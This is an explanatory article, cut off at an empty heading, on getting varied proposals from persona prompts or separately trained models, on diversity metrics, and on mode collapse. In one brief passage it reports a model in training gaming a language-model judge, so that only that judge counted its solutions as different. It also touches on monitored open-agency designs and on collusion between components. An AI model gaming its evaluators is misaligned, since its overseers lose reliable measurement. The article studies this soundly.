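# Prompted Personas and Separately Trained Models as Sources of Varied AI Proposals

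## Why a set of AI proposals needs variety, and how proposers can differ

In some AI systems, several proposers each offer an answer, idea or plan, and other models or people compare the proposals and pick one. A proposer is a language model, sometimes with a particular prompt placed before the request. One model can therefore act as several proposers if it receives a different instruction each time, such as "answer as a nurse" or "answer as an accountant". Alternatively, the proposers can be separately trained models, often from different companies. Both methods aim for variety, because a second proposal is useful only if it could differ from the first.

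Suppose a manager asks five proposers for a plan to cut a hospital's waiting times. One recommends a senior doctor at the triage desk, where staff sort arriving patients by urgency. Another recommends "physician-led triage". The other three suggest a rapid assessment team at the entrance, an earlier first examination, and consultants who see patients on arrival. All five are versions of the same plan, which is to have a doctor examine patients sooner.

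A second group of five might offer that triage plan once. Its other plans might be to discharge ward patients before noon so that beds free up sooner, to open an evening clinic next door for minor complaints, and to speed up laboratory results. The fifth might concern the wait for a specialist appointment instead: run extra sessions to clear the backlog, then protect slots for new patients. (A trial in Melbourne, whose protocol is *Application of the STAT model for demand management*, tests roughly that idea in eight specialties.)

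The difference matters because most of these plans will not work at any given hospital. *Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2022 review, sorts the causes of crowding into input (who arrives), throughput (what happens inside the department) and output (how patients leave it). All five triage plans act on throughput. According to *Models Predicting Hospital Admission of Adult Patients Utilizing Prehospital Data*, decades of work on triage, diagnosis and treatment made parts of the process more efficient but did little to reduce crowding. The main causes are in output, where patients who need a ward bed wait in the emergency department because none is free. A 2018 systematic review, *Emergency department crowding*, cites a Canadian study in which a 10% rise in hospital occupancy was associated with an 18-minute rise in the average stay in the department. If a manager with full wards received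 only the triage plans, none of them would remove most of the queue.

### Proposing, judging and carrying out as separate jobs

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes a design that relies heavily on this kind of variety. In an "open agency", people state the goal as a prompt, and generative models return many different plans, which separate critics help compare. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while monitors check the results and the plan changes in response. Drexler was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that holds a goal, plans out of sight and then acts. In a follow-up essay, *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, he leaves the choice of plan to people, with AI evaluations and explanations to support them.

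Such a system is attractive for safety because others must be able to inspect its plan before anything happens. Drexler expects the system to discard most of what its models generate, and he considers a poor explanation a good reason to reject a plan. A bad proposal therefore does little harm if some judge catches it.

A missing proposal costs more. If the proposers hand over plans $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $v(y)$ is how well plan $y$ would work, the best outcome open to the judges is

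$$\max(v(y_1), \dots, v(y_n)).$$

Better judges come closer to this maximum, but they cannot raise it. Drexler's design leaves room for revision, so a good critic could notice that nobody had mentioned ward beds and send the request back. But that critic would be doing a proposer's work, and would have to know about ward beds to do it. If the critic runs on the same model as the proposers, there is no particular reason to expect it to notice the omission.

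The design leaves open where the variety should come from. Drexler says that an open agency describes roles and relationships, and that one capable model could fill any or all of the roles. The follow-up essay adds that similar roles may need only different prompts, while roles that differ more may need further training. A later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, leans toward using several models. It assigns planning to competing generative models and lists diverse training among the things that hinder collusion between components. "Diverse proposals" could therefore mean anything from sampling the same model again with a new random seed to using a model from another company. How much variety each option adds depends on how a language model arrives at an answer.

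### How a language model produces a proposal

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest scattered over thousands of other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, until it draws a token that marks the end. For a request $x$ and a complete plan $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole plan is the product of the steps:

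$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. With the weights and the request fixed, the model defines a probability distribution over plans, and each run draws one plan from it.

Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature $T$, token $k$ gets a new probability proportional to $p(k)^{1/T}$. At $T = 1$ nothing changes, and "participants" is about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At $T = 0.5$ it is about 7 times as likely, and at $T = 2$ only 1.6 times. Because temperature acts on single tokens rather than whole plans, raising it may send the text in a new direction early on or only produce a sixth wording of the triage plan.

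Training sets a model's weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token across a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a story or a forum thread plausibly, the model has to represent what the characters know and want. They call these simulated characters personas.

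The developer then trains the base model further so that it follows instructions and gives the kind of answer people prefer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual steps, in which the model learns first from sequences of instructions and good responses, and then from instructions that each come with one preferred and one rejected response. The result is called an aligned model. Marks and colleagues think this further training mostly selects and refines one persona, the helpful Assistant, from the many available after pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

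A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a given person or in a given role. It adds a text $r$ to what the model conditions on, so the answer is drawn from $p_\theta(y \mid r, x)$, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the effect inside three aligned models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and averaged its internal activations over the answers. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, and the largest tracked how far a role lay from the default Assistant. For one model, Gemma 2 27B, they could also run the texts through the base version, and the dimensions were nearly identical. This suggests that the roles come mostly from pretraining. Consultant, analyst and reviewer, the roles a hospital planner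 would naturally ask for, lay close to the Assistant, so prompts for them may shift a model least.

### The ladder of differences

Pairs of proposers can be ordered by how much they have in common, from pairs that differ only in random sampling to pairs that share no training run.

| What differs between proposers | How proposal $i$ arises | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample | $y_i \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)$ | one set, $\theta$ |
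| Another prompt, such as a persona | $y_i \sim p_\theta(y \mid r_i, x)$ | one set, $\theta$ |
| Another fine-tuning of the same base | $y_i \sim p_{\theta_0 + \delta_i}(y \mid x)$ | different, from a shared start $\theta_0$ |
| Another pretraining run | $y_i \sim p_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)$ | different from the start |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and $\delta_i$ is the resulting change to its weights. A "mixture of experts" model counts as a single proposer here. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) note in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that its experts learn together in one run toward one objective and so share blind spots.

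The important distinction is between the rows with one set of weights and the rows with several. A plan can be missing from a set of proposals because the model gives it a low probability, or because the weights contain almost no information about it. More samples and better prompts can fix a low probability, but they can't make up for missing information unless the prompt supplies it, as it would if the manager pasted in last month's bed occupancy figures.

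A model may leave out an answer because it rarely gives it or because it can't produce it. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) shows both in an experiment that asked models to name people in various professions. Asked afresh many times, the models often returned the same few people. When prompted for more names over 100 rounds, Gemini 3 produced 88 valid ones on average. Its answers without that prompting covered about 3% of the names it could list, so most of its narrowness came from the low probability of the other names. With the same prompting, Qwen 2.5 produced only 26 valid names and Qwen 3 only 31, often mixed with invented people, and no model covered the full range of valid answers. The limit for the two Qwen models seems to lie much more in their weights.

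Singer and Garzino Demo describe a similar ladder of three steps, which they call stochasticity, perspective and constitution. They argue that a model prompted to reason as an economist weighs incentives and efficiency, that one prompted to reason as a political theorist considers power and precedent, and that a group of such agents gains the benefits of diverse heuristics from one underlying model. But they also hold that a model's internal critics share the gaps in its training data, such as a missing chemical interaction. The two claims are consistent if a persona prompt changes how a proposer uses the knowledge in its weights but adds no new knowledge. An economist persona and a nurse persona can then disagree about a great deal and still both lack the same fact.

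The ladder is ordered by shared training, and a higher step does not guarantee more variety. Fine-tuned variants inherit what their common base learned, along with its gaps, except where the extra training data fills them. Models from separate pretraining runs may have been trained on much of the same web text. In Dolma, one of the few large training sets open to inspection, Barolo finds that 85% comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Lu and colleagues found that the main persona dimension ordered the roles almost identically in models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair, although the lesser dimensions diverged. Separate pretraining makes it possible for two proposers to differ, but experiments are needed to tell whether they do.

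### Spread and independent errors

A designer wants two things from a set of proposers, and can get either without the other. Spread is how far apart the proposals are in meaning. Anyone can judge it from the proposals for a single request, without knowing which of them is any good, and there are several ways to put a number on it. Independence of errors concerns the proposers and their record over many requests. Proposers A and B err independently if a failure by A on some case makes a failure by B on that case no more likely:

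$$P(\text{A fails and B fails}) = P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B fails}).$$

If two proposers each miss the true cause of delay at one hospital in five, and their errors are independent, they should both miss it at one hospital in twenty-five. Error correlation is the excess over that figure. Estimating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong.

Proposals can differ widely and still share a blind spot, something that every proposer in the set misses. Suppose a hospital wants to reduce delays in its emergency department, and one model is given five persona prompts. The nurse persona proposes new triage training, the economist a bonus for shorter treatment times, the architect a new floor plan, the software engineer an app that spreads minor cases over the day, and the patients' advocate a phone line that directs people to their own doctors. Any sensible measure would give this set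 a high spread, but all five plans assume that the delay arises before or during treatment. If the actual cause is that the wards are full and treated patients have nowhere to go, all five fail for the same reason, and the judges have no useful plan to choose from.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, build a related distinction into a formula. They describe each agent by its model, persona, sampling settings and tools, and count two agents that reason in nearly identical ways as one "channel". The formula uses $K$, the number of effectively distinct channels, and $\alpha$, the chance that a further channel uncovers relevant evidence the others lacked. Under their assumptions, at most $(1-\alpha)^K$ of the initial uncertainty about the right answer remains. With five channels, this bound is about 3% when $\alpha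 = 0.5$, but 77% when $\alpha = 0.05$, which guarantees very little. The five hospital personas look like the second case, since they differ from one another but add little new evidence.

Conversely, two separately trained models might both propose earlier discharge at this hospital, in almost the same words, and so have no spread. If they tend to go wrong at different hospitals, their agreement is still some evidence that the plan is right, while agreement among the five personas would be almost none.

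## How the variety of a set of proposals is measured

Most current automated methods measure the variety of a set of proposals in three steps. An embedding model converts each proposal into a list of numbers, a similarity function compares every pair of lists, and a formula reduces the resulting table of similarity scores to a single score.

### From texts to a table of similarities

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. MiniLM, a small embedding model, turns a sentence into 384 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions. The usual comparison ignores the lengths of the arrows and keeps only the angle between them. If $\hat z_i$ is the embedding of proposal $i$, scaled to length 1, then the cosine similarity of proposals $i$ and $j$ is

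$$K_{ij} = \hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j.$$

The cosine similarity of two proposals is 1 when the arrows representing them point the same way and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. For $n$ proposals, these values fill an $n \times n$ table $K$, with ones on the diagonal because each proposal matches itself.

Suppose four proposers answer the hospital manager. Two want a senior doctor at the triage desk and two want ward patients discharged before noon, each in their own words. If the similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.2 across the pairs, the table is

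$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### From the table to a score

The simplest score is the mean pairwise cosine distance, the average of one minus the similarity over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - K_{ij}).$$

In the example, two pairs of plans are at distance 0.1 and four are at distance 0.8, so the average distance $D$ is about 0.57. Four moderately different plans, with every pair at distance 0.567, would give the same $D$, so the average doesn't distinguish four different ideas from two ideas that are each worded in two ways.

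Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a better summary from ecology. Ecologists often express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the species' shares. A wood with four equally common species has an effective number of 4, and a wood where one species makes up nearly all the trees has a number just above 1. Friedman and Dieng put the eigenvalues of $K/n$ in place of the species' shares, so nobody has to sort the items into species first:

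$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are never negative and add up to 1. Each is the share of the set that lies along one of $n$ perpendicular directions. For the four hospital plans they are 0.575, 0.375, 0.025 and 0.025. The first reflects what all four plans share, the second reflects the contrast between triage and discharge, and the two small ones reflect differences of wording within each pair. The four terms $-\lambda \ln \lambda$ are 0.318, 0.368, 0.092 and 0.092. Their sum is 0.870, and $e^{0.870}$ is about 2.4, so the set effectively contains 2.4 proposals. The four moderately different plans have the same mean distance but score 3.2.

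The Vendi Score of $n$ items is $n$ if they are all wholly dissimilar and 1 if they are identical. It is easier to interpret than average dissimilarity. For two, four and eight equal groups of identical items, with each group wholly unlike the others, the Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8. The average dissimilarity between pairs drawn with replacement is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so it changes little once a set is fairly varied.

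Yang and colleagues arrived at the same construction from another direction. Nobody can observe the channel count $K$ in their formula (not the similarity table above) while the right answer is unknown, so they estimate it from the agents' outputs with

$$K^* = 2^{H(\rho)}, \qquad H(\rho) = -\sum_{j} \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j,$$

where $\rho$ is the table of cosine similarities divided by the sum of its diagonal. That sum is $n$, and base 2 in the logarithm cancels base 2 in the power, so $K^*$ is exactly the Vendi Score with cosine similarity.

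For a set of proposals the score has one awkward property, which is that it falls when copies pile up. Nine copies of the triage plan and one wholly dissimilar plan about ward beds score 1.4, while five copies of each score 2. The judges can pick the same best plan from either set. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of scores with an adjustable order $q$:

$$VS_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

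The ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Lower orders give rare items more weight, and the paper recommends values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. At $q = 0.5$, the score of the nine-to-one set rises from 1.4 to 1.6. But an order that gives credit for a lone good idea also gives some credit for a paraphrase. The score of the first example rises from 2.4 to 2.8 because the two small eigenvalues that come from wording also gain weight.

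### Counting words, categories and groups

Older measures count words instead of using embeddings. A common one is the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) divided by the total number of n-grams. "Put a senior doctor at the triage desk" and "introduce physician-led triage" have no two-word sequence in common, so the pair gets a perfect score for $n = 2$ even though both describe the same plan.

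Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a refined version. They delete common words and academic boilerplate, then weight each remaining sequence $g$ by how rare it is across all the texts, written $\mathrm{IDF}(g)$:

$$\text{WDistinct-}n = \frac{\sum_{g \in \text{unique}} \mathrm{IDF}(g)}{\sum_{g \in \text{all}} \mathrm{IDF}(g)}.$$

Chen and colleagues had groups of agents write research proposals under five ways of organising the discussion. One arrangement scored higher than another on a measure of three-word sequences (0.73 against 0.64) but had a lower Vendi Score (4.6 against 5.6). Its proposals repeated fewer phrases but were closer together in meaning. Chen and colleagues treat the word measure as a check on repetition, not a measure of ideas.

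Where a list of categories already exists, one can count how many of them a set of proposals covers. Under the hospital review's categories of input, throughput and output, five triage plans would all count as throughput, so the set would cover one category of the three. This count is easy to understand, but it depends on the quality of the list and ignores differences between plans in the same category.

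The alternative is to have people sort the proposals into groups they define, then count the groups. This comes closest to what a manager means by "different plans", but it is slow, and people disagree about how fine the groups should be. A language model can do the sorting instead. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) describes a framework of this kind. It sorts sampled answers into non-equivalent groups and estimates the quality of each answer with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text.

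### Checks against human judges

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human grouping. The texts were one-sentence hypotheses explaining an odd observation, some written by people, some by models and some by both together. The researchers drew ten batches of 20 from these texts. Three annotators, who did not know the source of any batch, grouped hypotheses that were the same or very similar. Their counts of groups correlated with one another at 0.81 on average, so the human grouping was a fairly consistent standard for judging the automatic scores.

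Two embedding scores ranked the ten batches almost as the people did, each with a rank correlation of 0.92. One was the Vendi Score. The other was the researchers' own measure, the average of $1 - k$ over pairs of answers, where

$$k = \exp\big(-\lVert \phi - \phi' \rVert^2 / \sigma^2\big).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the two embeddings and $\sigma$ is the median distance between embeddings in that kind of task. The share of distinct two-word sequences reached only 0.39. It identified the most repetitive source, a single model without personas, whose answers fell into fewer than two groups per batch and for which its value was 0.44. For the other four sources its value was between 0.86 and 0.91, which did little to rank them. The difference between the two kinds of measure is large, though there were only ten batches.

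Chen and colleagues put a similar question to five doctoral students in AI. Each saw 100 pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which system had written them, and chose the set with the more diverse research ideas. The Vendi Score matched the majority's choice for 87% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mean pairwise cosine distance matched it for 81%. A third measure, the average similarity of each proposal to the mean embedding, matched it for 82%. This is not separate confirmation, because for embeddings of equal length and sets of equal size, the third measure is a rescaling of the mean pairwise distance and must rank sets in the same order.

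The plain average of pairwise distances does tolerably in both studies, so the advice in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) not to use it at all looks harsh. The paper tested 21 embedding measures on sets built to have a known order of diversity. A set could have more topics (variety), a more even division among topics (balance) or topics further apart (disparity). On sentences from Wikipedia, the average's correlation with the true order fell to about half of what it was on artificial data, while the Vendi Score averaged 0.77 and the best measure, Graph Entropy, 0.88. But each set held 10,000 sentences, so these results may not apply to a designer with five or twenty proposals. The safer conclusion is that the average is a crude measure and that the Vendi Score seldom does worse.

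All of these tests used ideas that differ in subject matter. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied a harder case, where two correct solutions to the same mathematics problem use different methods. Annotators with engineering degrees labelled 80 pairs of solutions as the same approach or different approaches, and the two labels for each pair agreed 80% of the time. Cosine distance and two-word overlap both often contradicted the human labels. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing the method, the reworded pairs measured as further apart than pairs that used different methods.

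Lee and colleagues then tested whether a score could rank one set of four solutions above another that used fewer approaches. The standard measures did well when the less varied set contained a single approach, but much worse when it contained two or three and the other set had one more. A language model that grouped the solutions by approach did better. It matched the human labels on 85% of pairs and differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had been unanimous.

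Hospital plans probably fall between the two cases. An embedding should separate a triage plan from a discharge plan, because they concern different parts of a hospital. Embeddings are weak at separating plans that share most of their vocabulary but differ in mechanism, such as two plans to free ward beds, one by discharging patients earlier and the other by moving recovering patients to a care home.

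Scores are also more trustworthy for comparing ways of prompting than for judging whether a single set of proposals is varied. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared ratings by a language-model judge, embedding scores and n-gram scores. For novelty, the judge and the embeddings correlated at 0.91 when each method's results were averaged over many responses. Agreement was weaker for individual outputs, and the n-gram scores were close to their maximum even for sets the judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5.

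### What can distort a score

The simplest source of error is comparing sets of different sizes. The Vendi Score of five proposals cannot exceed 5, even if the proposer could produce fifty different plans. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by drawing 20 answers from every source. Whether the score converges as the sample grows depends on the similarity function. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that the score converges with fewer than 10,000 items when the function works in a finite number of dimensions, as cosine similarity of embeddings does. In the paper's experiments, the score did not converge with a Gaussian function, the type Nguyen and colleagues used for their own measure.

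The choice of embedding model changes diversity scores and sometimes the ranking of the sets being compared. When Chen and colleagues switched embedding models, the Vendi Score of their most varied setting fell from 8.08 to 5.85. They report that the ranking of their five settings stayed the same, but in their table two settings swap places, scoring 6.08 and 5.57 under the first model and 4.13 and 4.14 under the second. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting balance and variety with one embedding model and reasonable with another. The choice of model mattered less for single pairs of texts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared three embedding models on 500 pairs of responses and found that each one's similarities related to other measures of likeness in much the same way. The same paper points out that a single embedding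 score does not show which properties make two texts alike.

Style and format can distort measures of how much proposals vary in meaning. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for these measures, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the Vendi Scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With an embedding model for writing style, the score for people was about twice as high, at 3.3 against 1.57. A general-purpose embedding may mix meaning and style, in which case a set of personas with strong voices would score higher than the variety of its ideas justifies. Shared text can have the opposite effect and make different ideas look alike. In the problems Lee and colleagues studied, correct solutions typically had about 61% of their words in common, mostly restated conditions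 and routine setup, and the standard measures were worst at separating approaches where the overlap was highest. Chen and colleagues made every proposal follow the same template of title, motivation, hypothesis and method, so that differences in layout would not count as differences in ideas. The template's shared parts may, however, make all the texts look a little more alike.

A set can also be varied because many of its proposals are bad. If the fifth hospital plan is to repaint the waiting room, the Vendi Score rises even though the plan doesn't help the manager. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing their score with a measure of quality. A language-model judge can err in the opposite direction. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) raised temperature until models produced unintelligible text, and the judge often rated poor responses as less diverse.

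Yang and colleagues account for answer quality by computing $K^*$ twice, once over the agents that answered correctly and once over those that answered wrongly. In the most accurate groups, $K^*$ tended to be larger for the correct answers than for the wrong ones. The researchers take this as a sign that variety in sound reasoning helps. However, the pattern may be partly arithmetic, since an accurate group has more correct answers than wrong ones and $K^*$ tends to grow with the number of items.

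Absolute scores mean little without a baseline. Suppose an embedding model gives even unrelated hospital plans a similarity of 0.6, because they all mention patients, wards and waiting. Four unrelated plans would then score 2.6, barely more than the 2.4 of the two pairs of paraphrases under the first model. A rule such as "similarity above 0.8 means the same idea" has the same problem, because 0.8 may be unusually high under one model and ordinary under another. Nguyen and colleagues divide each score by the score of answers written by people working alone, so 0.33 means a third of the human variety on that task. The lack of an agreed baseline is also central to a dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", the claim that different language models give much the same answers to open questions.

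Finally, a score becomes less reliable once someone optimises it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model during training for producing solutions that a language-model judge grouped as different approaches. Over the course of training, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to a second judge not used in training. The model had found solutions that only the first judge counted as different. A designer who tries hundreds of persona prompts and keeps the set with the highest Vendi Score faces a milder form of the same risk.

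### Why a high score does not show independent errors

All these scores are computed from the texts of the proposals, and the quality checks add only a judgement about each text, so none of them measures whether proposals tend to fail together. The four hospital plans score 2.4 whatever is causing the delay, and the five personas' plans would score high even if all of them failed. Averaging the score over a hundred hospitals does not help, because two proposers could write very different plans for every hospital and still fail at the same ones.

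Despite the name "effective channels", $K^*$ counts directions in embedding space and does not estimate $\alpha$, the chance that a new channel adds relevant evidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it measures variety of meaning, not variety of relevant information. In their results on ARC, a set of school science questions, giving agents different personas raised $K^*$ about three times as much as giving them different underlying models, but the different models improved accuracy more. The main attraction of $K^*$ is that it can be computed without knowing which answers were wrong, but this also means it cannot measure error correlation.

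## Repeated sampling and temperature in one aligned model

The simplest way to get several proposals is to send one model the same request several times. But an aligned model tends to give much the same answer each time, even where many good answers exist. Researchers call this mode collapse. For example, a hospital manager who asks five times for a triage plan may well get the same plan in five wordings.

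Newer models have the same problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed fitness products in 99 separate sessions of ten ideas each. The researchers classified every idea by its health goal, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. GPT-4o's ideas covered 89 combinations of the three, while the same number of ideas from people covered 209. OpenAI's later gpt-5.6-sol covered only 68, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 63.

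### Why preference training concentrates the answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers in which raters, either people or models, preferred one to the other. From many such pairs the developer estimates a reward $r(y)$ for each answer. The developer then adjusts the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the usual objective, which in the notation used here is

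$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ is the model after it, and $\beta$ sets the cost of departing from the original. The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the triage plan and the early-discharge plan start out equally likely, and 60% of raters prefer triage. The gap between two answers' estimated rewards is usually the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, here $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the triage plan becomes $e^{4.05} \approx 58$ times as likely as the other, so a 60–40 preference among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers. *Diverse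 Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that two common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, overrepresent the majority's choice in this way. It puts the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so this example uses the mildest value in that range.

The favoured answer is also likely to be conventional. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) cites earlier work as finding that preference data have a typicality bias, meaning that raters tend to prefer familiar kinds of answers.

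Early evidence of the effect came from comparing finished models. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, varying the gender, ethnicity, education and other traits of the supposed author. The newest and most heavily aligned model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly named characters Amara, Rachel and Mary, whoever the author was meant to be. However, the three models differed in more than one training step, so the comparison could not identify which step was responsible. Kirk and colleagues had reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of answers both to a single request and across requests. Murthy and colleagues later reported that alignment reduces conceptual diversity.

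### Which training stages narrow the answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released a copy after every stage of training. All the versions they tested were trained from one base model with 7 billion weights. For each request, they drew 16 answers and computed the mean pairwise cosine distance between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

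| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Spread left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference training is therefore only part of the explanation, since both full versions lost the most variety earlier, when they learned to imitate example answers. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models and reproduced their narrow range, which left little variety for preference training to remove. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and kept more variety at that stage. Preference training then removed more than a third of what remained. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began as a copy of Think after Think's first stage and then regained some of the lost variety.

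The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. The Vendi Score of 16 answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final versions. On story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the loss of variety was an improvement, because the models gave fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, more than 90% of the narrowing came from the loss of wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained among correct answers. A language-model judge also preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems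 on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature seems the natural remedy. If a model chose directly among ideas with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a temperature $T$ would change them as it changes those of tokens:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the triage plan a probability of 0.90, early discharge 0.08 and an evening clinic 0.02. At $T = 2$ the formula takes the square roots, 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141, and divides each by their sum, 1.373, which gives about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The chance that five draws include the evening clinic at least once rises from 10% to 42%.

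In practice, temperature acts on each token, which makes it less helpful. In an aligned model, the tokens that determine which plan comes next are often nearly certain, while many tokens that affect only the phrasing are not. Suppose the model gives "triage" a probability of 0.999 and "discharge" 0.001 at the token that determines the plan, and elsewhere gives "introduce" 0.6 and "adopt" 0.4. At $T = 1.5$, the chance of "discharge" is still only 1%, and the wording, which already varied, varies a little more.

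Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely at every step. Suppose that 10,000 tokens would make no sense at a given point, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled at $T = 1$. About one 200-token plan in 500 then contains a nonsense token. At $T = 2$, each of these tokens becomes about 30,000 times as likely relative to the most likely token, and roughly one token in four is nonsense.

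Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse how temperature affects recall, the share of acceptable texts that a model's output covers. They show mathematically, in a simplified setting, that recall can rise with temperature up to a point but then falls. In a toy arithmetic task, recall rose and then dropped to zero. On contest programming problems, they measured recall as the gain from 100 attempts over one, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. It improved little or not at all before declining.

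### Experiments that change only the sampling settings

In a 2024 study of whether temperature is "the creativity parameter" of language models, Peeperkorn and colleagues found no significant correlation between temperature and cohesion, roughly how well the parts of a text fit together. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) likewise found that temperature had little effect on "convergent creativity".

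In tests that count ideas, raising the temperature usually has a small effect. For GPT-4o's fitness products, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations from 89 to 97, closing 8 of the 120-combination gap between the model and people. At 2.0 the text was often too garbled to classify. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), the diversity score of GPT-4o's product ideas was 0.618 at temperature 0 and 0.679 at temperature 1.

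Some experiments do not fit this pattern. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that diversity kept increasing with temperature up to 2.0, the highest value tested, but English answers at 2.0 were only about as varied as answers at 1.0 from a model that reasoned in a mix of languages. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), where models responded to one another over many turns, meaning usually shifted most at intermediate temperatures and less at both extremes.

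Temperature affects wording more regularly. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts that several models wrote at temperatures 0 and 1. Vocabulary was no less varied at 1 than at 0 in every case except one model's Czech. Broader style may hardly change, since *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on it. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered their base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, variety of wording fell by 18% and variety of meaning by 11%. They also changed another sampling setting, so the comparison is rough, but 11% is small next to the 62% that Think lost in its first training stage.

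Some models leave the designer no choice. The interface for gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting.

### Top-p and min-p sampling

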